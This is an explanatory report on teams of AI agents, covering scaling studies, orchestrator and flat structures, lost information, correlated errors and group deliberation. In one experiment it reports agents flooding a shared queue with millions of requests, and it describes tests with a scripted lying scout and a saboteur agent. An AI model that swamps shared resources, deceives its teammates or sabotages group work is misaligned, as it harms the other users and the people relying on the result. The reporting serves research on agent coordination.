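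The figures for small teams come from only 10 or 11 runs per task, so the "best of ten teams" is close to the single best run observed. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but its estimates were often far off when many attempts failed or when scores bunched below a ceiling. On 9 tasks, it predicted a higher best score for 100 separate agents than any agent reached. All of these comparisons also require a verifier to identify the best team's answer.

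Teams may help less when the model is stronger. Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams beat separate agents on three, although on one of those their lead shrank from 11 per cent at 10 agents to 2 per cent at 100. Separate agents did slightly better on the proof task, where teams of the smaller model had gained the most. Three tasks were ties, and on the last, separate agents led until both methods reached the maximum score.

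### A game that only teams finished

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) uses ARC-AGI-3 as its main test. This is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules, the controls and the goal. Each game has several levels. Identical agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared a folder in which they recorded findings, failures and scores. Each agent had to claim a different approach at the start.

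The clearest result came from a game labelled LP85. Teams of five finished it in 13 of 20 trials (65 per cent), while single agents failed in all 64. Zero successes in 64 trials are compatible with a single-agent success rate of up to about 4.6 per cent. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of five separate agents would finish is only 21 per cent, so communication almost certainly helped.

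Over all 25 games, teams of five finished 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. Park and colleagues estimate that matching the team would take 33 separate agents. The gain is concentrated in a few games, as teams of five finished only four of the 25 even once. Newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on these games, so a finding that only a team can finish a game applies only to the model tested.

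Park and colleagues also varied the number of moves allowed on LP85 and another game, SB26. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves did not catch up with the team, and finished neither game. But when five agents had to share one agent's moves, they did worse than a single agent with the same total, so each agent needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing.

The pattern is similar when measured in tokens. Teams were behind separate agents until each member had written about 400,000 tokens, because coordination takes effort before it helps. By the end, teams had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching the results of a team of five would have required enough separate agents to write 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. These figures count only tokens written. Agents in a team also have to read the shared folder, so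 including tokens read would reduce the team's advantage.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a model in which a task has several stages. Suppose agent A needs one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, while agent B needs eight and two. Each would take ten hours alone. If they share their progress, A finishes the first stage after one hour, and B continues from there and finishes the second two hours later. The team takes three hours. In general, the best of k separate agents takes

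T(best) = the smallest, over agents, of the sum of each agent's stage times

while a team that shares every advance takes

T(team) = the sum, over stages, of the fastest agent's time

Agents that share their advances never take longer to finish a task than the same agents working separately, as long as sharing takes no time and the agents keep searching in different ways. They also need a way to recognise an advance before they build on it. If a task has only one stage that anyone can check, sharing saves no time.

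In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the official verifier runs only after the agents have finished, so they can't use it to check their work along the way. Pairs of communicating agents solved 60.7 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 62.4 per cent for two agents working separately with the better result counted. The difference is about one and a half tasks, so this small test mainly shows that communication brought no large gain.

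Agents could build on one another's ideas more easily in a task with a running score, which was to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its program was slow and the score barely improved for half an hour. A second agent worked from the written description to build a version fast enough to search more thoroughly. A third improved it by also counting contact with the walls. The team's packing left 5.5 per cent of the area empty on average, while the best of 60 single runs left 11.7 per cent. The 20 teams of three had the same total agent-hours as the 60 single agents.

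In a longer test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, worked as a team for 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

This study included no teams with more than five members. Wang and colleagues found that a single team kept its advantage up to about ten agents. Beyond that, adding more teams was usually better than enlarging the existing one.

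### Searching for software vulnerabilities

A team can also do better by choosing where to work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

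The team found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about 3.2. But the separate agents could search only each project's core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find flaws at similar rates per token. Much of the team's apparent efficiency therefore came from being able to search where flaws were easier to find. To measure the effect of communication, Anthropic would also need to test separate agents that could search all the same code as the team.

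The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and the separate agents found nine that the much larger team search missed. A company trying to make its software safe may therefore gain more from using both methods than from knowing which is cheaper. Some agents in the team built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The task suits parallel work unusually well, because an agent that overlooks a flaw does not hinder the other agents' searches.

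### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team so far to attract wide attention worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken a few days to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Establishing that the proof is correct requires other mathematicians, or software that checks every logical step, to verify it.

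Even if the proof is sound, it is weak evidence for the value of teams, because OpenAI did not run a comparison with fewer agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but testing this would have been very expensive. He gave most of the credit to the new model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," according to the newsletter Understanding AI. His figure is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and even if it is right, the team may still have saved a great deal of time.

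The same newsletter reports a more controlled comparison from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Going from one agent to ten produced the biggest improvement, and adding more agents helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly saved time on those tasks.

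Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much speed more agents buy. He uses a formula from economics in which N workers make progress N^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, doubling the number of workers doubles the speed. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it is lower when workers duplicate or disrupt one another's work. Ord puts it between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. The formula then gives:

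| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Total agent-hours compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times | 8 to 32 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times | 16 to 100 times |

If 10,000 agents took three days, the formula suggests that 1,000 would take between 10 and 15 days, and one agent between ten months and five years. These are rough extrapolations, because Ord's estimate is for a different model from the one behind the Navier–Stokes result, and no one knows whether λ stays constant up to 10,000 agents. Unlike Amdahl's law, N^λ sets no upper limit on speed. The formula also assumes that one agent would eventually finish, but the LP85 results give some reason to doubt that for certain tasks.

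Training models alongside other agents may raise λ. Brown says OpenAI now sometimes does this, giving the models tools for sending messages. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Tests of those models may therefore understate what newer teams can do.

### Which tasks favour teams

Teams are best suited to long tasks that a single agent rarely completes and where a scorer can confirm partial progress, such as Park and colleagues' games and Wang and colleagues' proof task. If the scorer can judge only the final result, separate attempts are the better default, because they are simpler and agents cannot mislead one another. A single agent is usually enough for a short question whose relevant facts all fit in one context window.

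Tasks whose parts affect one another are harder to divide, but teams can still do well on them with the right feedback. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents planned routes for robots sharing a floor, with each agent responsible for a few robots. A checking program reported collisions to the agents and accepted only changes that improved the overall plan. With this feedback, three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of one agent controlling all the robots. Without it, the team rarely avoided collisions. On a larger floor plan, six agents finished their search about twice as fast as one. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.39 in Ord's formula, which is below his range. Ilin and Richtárik acknowledge that a team costs more in total.

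A tight deadline can justify that extra cost, but a research group with a fixed budget and no deadline would do better with fewer agents and more time, as long as a single agent keeps making progress. On the network task, the single agent had almost stopped making progress after six hours.

A few trial runs can show whether teams are worth trying on a new task. They give a rough mean and standard deviation for single agents and for teams, and the best-of-many formula then compares the two at the full budget. The option with the higher mean is not always the better choice. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks was to write a fast program for running a language model on a graphics chip. Teams of ten averaged 1.33 and single agents 0.72, but most attempts failed and scored zero, so having many attempts mattered more than having a higher average. The formula predicted a best score of 2.51 for 100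 separate agents and 2.33 for ten teams of ten. The measured scores were 2.36 and 2.16.

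## How agents divide work and communicate

How a team divides its work determines which facts each agent sees, and therefore what the team can notice. Suppose four agents review 40 documents before a client buys a company. The accounts list last year's revenue as $42 million, but a loan agreement lists it as $38 million. A good report would warn the client about the difference.

### One task in four structures

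Four independent agents would each review ten documents without contacting one another, and a program would then join their reports. If two documents give conflicting revenue figures, the figures may end up in different reports. No agent would compare them, so the client would receive both without being warned that they conflict. The only delay would come at the end, when the program waits for the slowest agent.

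With an orchestrator, the review has three steps:

1. The orchestrator gives each of the other three agents a share of the documents.
2. Each sub-agent reads its share in its own context window and sends back a summary.
3. The orchestrator compares the summaries, asks follow-up questions and writes the report.

The orchestrator can catch the mismatch only if both figures reach it, and a sub-agent may leave out a figure that looks unimportant on its own. The orchestrator must also pass on anything one sub-agent finds that another needs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, warns that important details are often lost after several such handoffs.

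An orchestrator can also slow a team down by waiting for its workers. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild programs that they could run but whose code they could not see. When the lead agent waited for its workers, the team took 3.5 times as long as a single agent. When the lead kept working, the team took 1.4 times as long but scored about 6 points lower, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. Detailed instructions, including one to collect every report first, closed the gap in scores but raised the time to 3.1 times a single agent's.

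In a flat team, the agents claim documents on a shared board and post what they find. The agent with the loan agreement can see the other revenue figure and flag the problem itself, but only if the agent that found the figure thinks it worth posting and the agent with the loan agreement reads the post. Anthropic tested this kind of sharing with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, and each decisive fact for the better option was known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

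Agents in a flat team don't have to wait for a manager, but they also have no one to decide when the work is finished. Two agents can keep replying to each other's posts without making progress. Anthropic's guide recommends a stopping rule, such as a time limit or an agent that decides when the board contains a good enough answer.

A hybrid keeps the orchestrator and lets the sub-agents message one another. The two agents with conflicting figures could then compare the figures directly, if one messages the other. But every agent has more to read and may get different requests from the orchestrator and its peers.

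### The 260-configuration study

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with all four structures, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their flat teams debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. They ran every combination on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. A later revision added two more benchmarks, for which one of the nine models was no longer available. That makes 4 × 9 × 5 + 2 × 8 × 5 = 260 configurations. The results depended heavily on the type of task:

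| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

The changes are relative, so +81 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Flat teams did almost as well as orchestrated ones on financial analysis, with a gain of 75 per cent, and were the best structure for web research (+9 per cent) and office tasks (+6 per cent). Over all tasks and structures, the average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent, or practically nothing.

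Financial analysis suits a team because it splits into parts that agents can research separately, such as news, company filings and operations. A single agent tended to run out of steps before it had covered them all. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short chains in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the recipe job took one step and the inventory job was unnecessary. The team then spent much of its budget on messages about these jobs.

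Kim and colleagues report giving teams and single agents the same total number of reasoning tokens. But single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as orchestrated teams, at nearly the same average success rate. This suggests that the matched total left out many of the tokens the teams used to communicate. If so, the teams' gains on financial analysis partly reflect their use of more tokens. The last two rows of the table also come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

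The study found that teams of agents failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. It also estimated, from the agents' logs, the extra work that coordination failures cause. This measure of error, which does not count wrong answers, grew 17.2-fold with independent agents, 7.8-fold in flat teams, 5.1-fold in hybrids and 4.4-fold with an orchestrator.

Errors did not spread between independent agents because those agents never communicated. Their mistakes still went straight into the merged result because the program that joined their outputs did not compare them. An orchestrator can catch some of these mistakes. The rate of overlooking a fact that had already come up was 24.1 per cent with independent agents, 11.2 per cent in flat teams and 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, occurred at a rate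 of 12.4 per cent in hybrids, compared with 1.8 per cent under an orchestrator alone.

### Why gains shrink as the single agent improves

The better a single agent performs, the less a team can improve on it. If one agent already solves 80 per cent of tasks, a team can gain at most 20 percentage points, compared with 65 if the agent solves 35 per cent. The overhead of coordination does not shrink in the same way, and a team can also fail at tasks that one agent would have solved. Kim and colleagues expect extra agents to do more harm than good once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of tasks.

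This threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. The part that matters here is

effect of more agents ≈ (0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + number of agents)

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The bracket is zero when P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 45 per cent.

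Kim and colleagues call the shrinking gains their most robust finding. However, the effect of −0.236 was only suggestive once they corrected for testing many effects at once, and it did not hold up when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The result that passed both checks was a different one, that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. The 45 per cent threshold has some separate support, because it fitted about 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark added in the revision. But flat teams did better than single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already solved 63 per cent of them. The threshold is therefore best treated as a rough guide.

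The ranking of structures can also change with how they are built. In *AutoSwarm*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) tested adapted versions of the four on 117 Minecraft problems with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A single agent solved 60.7 per cent. Hybrids solved 52.1 per cent, orchestrated teams 48.7 per cent and flat teams 39.3 per cent, so communication again made results worse. But independent agents, the worst structure in the earlier study, solved 70.1 per cent. In this version they worked in a shared environment and no program joined their outputs, so one agent's moves may have helped another. The gain may also partly reflect the extra computing that several agents use, and each structure ran only once.

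### When a manager helps and when it hurts

Kim and colleagues' best structure for financial analysis had an orchestrator, but Wang and colleagues got worse results when they added one to the flat teams of ten described in the previous section. The orchestrator replaced the forum, and the workers could no longer communicate with one another directly. On all three tasks they report, the orchestrated teams did worse than both the flat teams and the same number of separate agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the workers having to wait for the orchestrator and learning of one another's findings only through it.

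The two findings are compatible because the orchestrators had different jobs. In financial analysis, no program can check whether an agent's part is right, and the parts have to be combined into one answer, so an orchestrator adds both checking and merging. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, each agent worked on a complete solution and could call the scorer at any time, and every teammate could use a better program as soon as an agent posted it. The team already had a reliable check and nothing to merge, so the orchestrator mainly added delay. This explanation is an inference, and running both structures on the same tasks with and without a scorer would test it directly. Kim and colleagues' results fit it only loosely, because flat teams came close to orchestrated ones even on financial analysis.

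Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, also found that a team led by a coordinator took longer than other teams to build web applications of similar quality, with similar token use. They also varied the number of agents from 1 to 32. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use rose with every increase in team size.

When a lead agent manages a team, its choice of which work to delegate affects the results. Samway and colleagues compared leads that delegated only planning, only coding or only testing with leads that delegated all three. When the lead delegated only planning, workers explored how the original program behaved and the lead wrote all the code. This setup scored as well as full delegation at half the cost. Using more than four coders brought little improvement, because they split the code into more files for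 the lead to integrate.

Cheap models were good enough for planning. A strong lead with cheap planners achieved 47.5 per cent of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9 per cent of the added cost, whereas cheap coders lowered the team's score below that of a single strong agent. Planning helped partly because the hard part was discovering how the program behaved. On a second benchmark, which supplied the file layout and the tests, delegating the coding worked best.

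### Building a game together

Agents interfere with one another most when they all change the same thing. Anthropic studied this by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and code repository. One prompt only told the agents to form teams and work together. A second prescribed teams such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference.

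The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, which is how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

| Model | Proposed changes merged | Work in shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few | Yes, with frequent conflicts |
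| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | More |

In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned the changes. The share of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the group grew from 10 to 80 agents. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

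None of this produced a good game, because in every version the games ran too fast or too slow for people, had confusing interfaces and were very hard to learn. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents can combine their work without collisions, but not that the result is good. Avoiding shared files makes sense when the parts are separate, but it becomes a weakness when a feature spans many files, because no agent makes the parts fit together.

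### Old failure classes and newer evidence

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, published by Mert Cemri and colleagues in 2025, catalogues 14 ways in which agent teams of that time failed. These fall into three classes: specification failures, which come from unclear tasks or roles; misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring or withholding what another needs; and verification failures, in which nobody checks the result properly. The catalogue describes older models, so its value now depends on whether newer teams still fail in these ways.

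Agents still have trouble passing on information. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts, much like the one between the two revenue figures above, in the files of 11 document reviews. Under similar spending limits, three models worked alone, with the option of delegating, and with a rule that only sub-agents could read the documents.

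| Arrangement | Someone read both numbers | Both numbers reached the lead | The report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Teams required to delegate found more of the evidence but lost most of it between the sub-agents and the lead. The loss depended on how the documents were split. When one sub-agent happened to read both conflicting numbers, the team flagged 34.2 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 22.5 per cent for a single agent on the same cases. When the numbers went to different sub-agents, the team flagged only 10.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the single agent. Developers can't solve this by giving conflicting documents to the same agent, because they don't know in advance which ones conflict.

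The overall gap between a single agent and required delegation is only 13 conflicts out of 438 observations, and one of the three models did slightly better with required delegation. Single agents also missed most of the conflicts they had read. Results were best with optional delegation, but two of the models delegated in fewer than half of those runs, and their sub-agents passed on almost none of the conflicting pairs. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from teamwork.

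Specification failures look easier to fix. Samway and colleagues' lead agents stopped finishing early once they were instructed to collect every report. Li and colleagues built a team, also called AutoSwarm, in which each assignment states the expected output and the conditions for accepting it, and a supervisor reviews the work before other agents can use it. The team solved 74.4 per cent of the Minecraft problems. Removing the detailed specifications lowered that to 70.1 per cent, while removing the reviews lowered it further, to 61.5 per cent, barely more than a single agent solved.

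A reviewing agent also needs specific criteria. Anthropic warns that one told only to judge whether work is good will approve almost anything. The three classes from 2025 therefore still describe how teams fail. In the clearest new case, a team can lose the fact that mattered even when every sub-agent writes an accurate summary. This failure is less obvious than agents misunderstanding each other.

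### From scripted roles to training together

In many of the teams described so far, a developer wrote each agent's role in advance. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Research, in which the prompts fixed roles such as searching and adding citations, as well as how many agents to start. Epoch AI reports that this system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent in Anthropic's own evaluation, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the two were not compared on equal budgets.

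Epoch AI expected such scripts to fade, comparing them to the phrase "let's think step by step". People once added that phrase to prompts to improve a model's reasoning, but it became unnecessary when developers trained models to reason. Developers could train models to coordinate in a similar way. Several copies of a model attempt a task together, using tools to start new agents and send messages, and a verifier scores the result. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, including the choice of whether to delegate. One difficulty is that a single team score does not show which agent's message helped.

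The main reason to expect this change is that whoever writes a script has to anticipate the task. A trained model could start two agents for one job and none for the next, while a fixed rule might start 50 for a simple question. Epoch AI links its forecast to Noam Brown of OpenAI, who has argued that research on multi-agent training should heed the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use a lot of computing power tend to beat rules written by hand. Brown later said that OpenAI sometimes trains models alongside other agents, which suggests that the change has begun. Such training may also teach unwanted habits, and a later section covers the 2026 incidents that people have linked to it.

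There is still little public evidence of how much joint training helps. Sonnet 5's results on the game are what one would expect if models were learning to coordinate, but it differs from earlier models in many other ways. In Li and colleagues' Minecraft test, the mode of OpenAI's Codex that starts its own sub-agents solved 59.0 per cent of the 117 problems, two fewer than Codex working as a single agent. The task is poorly suited to teams, so this result is weak evidence about longer projects. Epoch AI also limited its forecast to agents from the same developer or user. Agents from competing companies may meet without having trained together, and they may have different goals.

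## When similar agents make the same mistakes

In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". A name clash is easy to fix, but agents that pick the same name may also pick the same wrong approach, leaving few that tried something else.

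### Why copies choose alike

A language model turns the text in its context window into a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. Copies given the same text produce the same probabilities, so only the draws differ. If a model gives one branch name a 60 per cent chance, an average of 18 out of 30 copies will produce it.

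Agents that share a model will often make the same choice, even with many options, if the model strongly favours a few. Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without guidance on the subject, and in several runs more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, each agent had to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws a scene by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

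When agents are similar, a rare error by one agent can become a rare failure of the whole group. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of misreading an instruction. If their errors are independent, an average of three agents misread it each time, and the chance that more than half do is below one in a hundred million. If the agents always misread together, all 30 are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The average is still three errors, but only the group with independent errors nearly always has enough correct members to notice the problem.

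Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation, though these experiments had no human groups for comparison.

### Too many requests at once

Similar choices are especially harmful when agents compete for a limited resource. In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with a fixed capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their jobs through, they wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Sending more requests helps an agent only if the others don't do the same, and 22 of these programs could send 2.4 million requests in about an hour. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system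 accepts when agents send requests less often, so it is unclear how many jobs were lost to the excess requests.

A resource can also overload when each agent asks for only one place. Suppose four warehouse robots share two charging points, and each decides separately every hour whether to go. If each goes with probability one half, the chance that three or four turn up is

P(3) + P(4) = 4/16 + 1/16 = 5/16 = 31.25%

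If all four robots always made the same choice, but still went to charge half the time, the charging points would be overloaded for half the hours and empty for the other half. Average demand would still be two robots.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put language models in this position. The agents could not communicate, but they saw how many had gone in each of the last five to ten rounds. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there was an overload, and otherwise lost a point. With four agents and two places, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reason alike about the same short history, so if the last two rounds were quiet, they all conclude that it is safe to go.

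Moving together cannot be the whole explanation. If average demand is two, overload can happen in at most two thirds of rounds. The larger models exceeded that rate, so they must have asked for more than two places on average. Four independent agents would overload the resource just as often if each went about 74 per cent of the time. The scoring also encourages agents to go more than half the time. When the other agents go about 65 per cent of the time, going and staying away earn the same score on average, and if all the agents go at that rate, they overload the resource in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models came close to that figure, so they may simply have been trying to score points, as instructed.

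The comparison between large and small models is weak for other reasons:

- The 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the model, the personality prompts and the method of adding randomness all at once, and Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the two overload rates.
- Personality prompts had a very large effect. In runs with three large-model agents and one place, overload ranged from 25 per cent when all were "cautious" to 89 per cent when all were "optimistic".
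- The models are old. The smaller ones included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- One result does not fit the headline figure. Nearly all the large-model agents in four-agent runs fell into a category whose members took part in an overload in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. An overload rate of 72.5 per cent requires an average of at least 54 per cent.

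The study therefore gives little reason to think that more capable models are worse at sharing, but better evidence that language models don't find a safe rate of requests by themselves. Mori and Johnson propose that a model set the probability that a robot goes to the charging points, and that a random-number generator make each decision. If each robot went 30 per cent of the time, overload would fall to about 8 per cent, but on average only 1.2 robots would turn up for the two charging points. A rota would avoid both overload and unused charging points.

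### Facts that only one member knows

Groups also fail by agreeing too early. Anthropic's hidden-profile test used groups of four in which only one agent knew each decisive fact. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 usually chose the better option, but no other model's groups did so more than 36 per cent of the time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority in 31 per cent of episodes, so the weaker groups performed close to chance or below it, even after discussion.

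For the group to succeed, the agent that holds a decisive fact has to recognise its importance and mention it, and the others have to give it more weight than their apparent agreement. Human groups have trouble with both. Members often don't mention a fact that only they know, or they drop it once a consensus has formed.

A second test examined the opposite risk, that an agent trusts other agents too readily. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The listener could still identify the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while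 the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent.

Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting across the board would fix one problem and worsen the other. An agent that gives more weight to a lone agent's report will do better on hidden profiles, but a lying scout will fool it more often. An agent could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the report contradicts facts that other agents have observed, as a liar's does, or only the conclusion they have reached, as the decisive fact in a hidden profile does. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that doing better on one doesn't always mean doing worse on the other.

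People also have outside help with this problem. A reputation for lying hurts the liar, and courts give less weight to testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness. Agents often meet with no record of which ones were right last time. An operator could keep that record for them, but a scout that had always been honest could still start lying.

### When a team compromises with its expert

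A team may know which member to trust and still not follow its advice. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) used an exercise that psychologists developed for human groups, in which a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent in each team of four was the expert and received NASA's reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings had 79 per cent more error than the expert's. The figure was 82 per cent when the other agents knew which agent was the expert, so identifying the expert was not the main difficulty. According to earlier research cited in the paper, human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

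In one transcript, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low on the list because the crew was on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent agreed that there were valid points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to have larger errors relative to their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while teams whose members deferred more to the expert tended to have smaller ones (−0.44).

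If agents give every view equal weight, the expert's ranking counts for a quarter of the result in a team of four and an eighth in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues did find that larger teams fell further behind their expert. The same dilution protects a team from a saboteur. When one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, the results got only slightly worse. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, so newer models may handle expertise better.

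The paper's best-known figure is harder to interpret. On five standard benchmarks, teams of stronger and more varied models fell short by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent of an ideal that scores whenever at least one member is right. This gap doesn't measure how the teams compare with the best single model. The ideal is also very generous on multiple-choice tests, because if four agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 68 per cent of the time.

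| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told which member to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

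Teams without a hint came within two points of the best single model on four of the benchmarks and fell well behind only in mathematics. With a hint naming the strongest member for each question, they beat that model on four, but a real team would rarely have this information. Each benchmark used only 100 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. The evidence that teams hold experts back comes mainly from the ranking exercises. For the benchmarks, the safer conclusion is that discussion added nothing over using the best model alone.

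### More agents, few new ideas

When a group's job is to come up with ideas, agreement is a drawback even if every idea is sound. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals, mainly using the model DeepSeek-V3. In each setting, the groups held 50 separate discussions of every topic, each producing one proposal. The researchers compared the proposals using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. It is 1 if all the proposals are the same and equals the number of proposals if they have nothing in common. The score matched the judgement of human experts in 87 per cent of comparisons.

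As groups grew from three agents to seven, the variety score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents gives a total of 3.1 for the small groups and 3.3 for the large ones. The four extra agents therefore brought almost no new ideas, but total variety still rose slightly, so "collapse" is too strong a word for this result. Each group wrote one proposal whatever its size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

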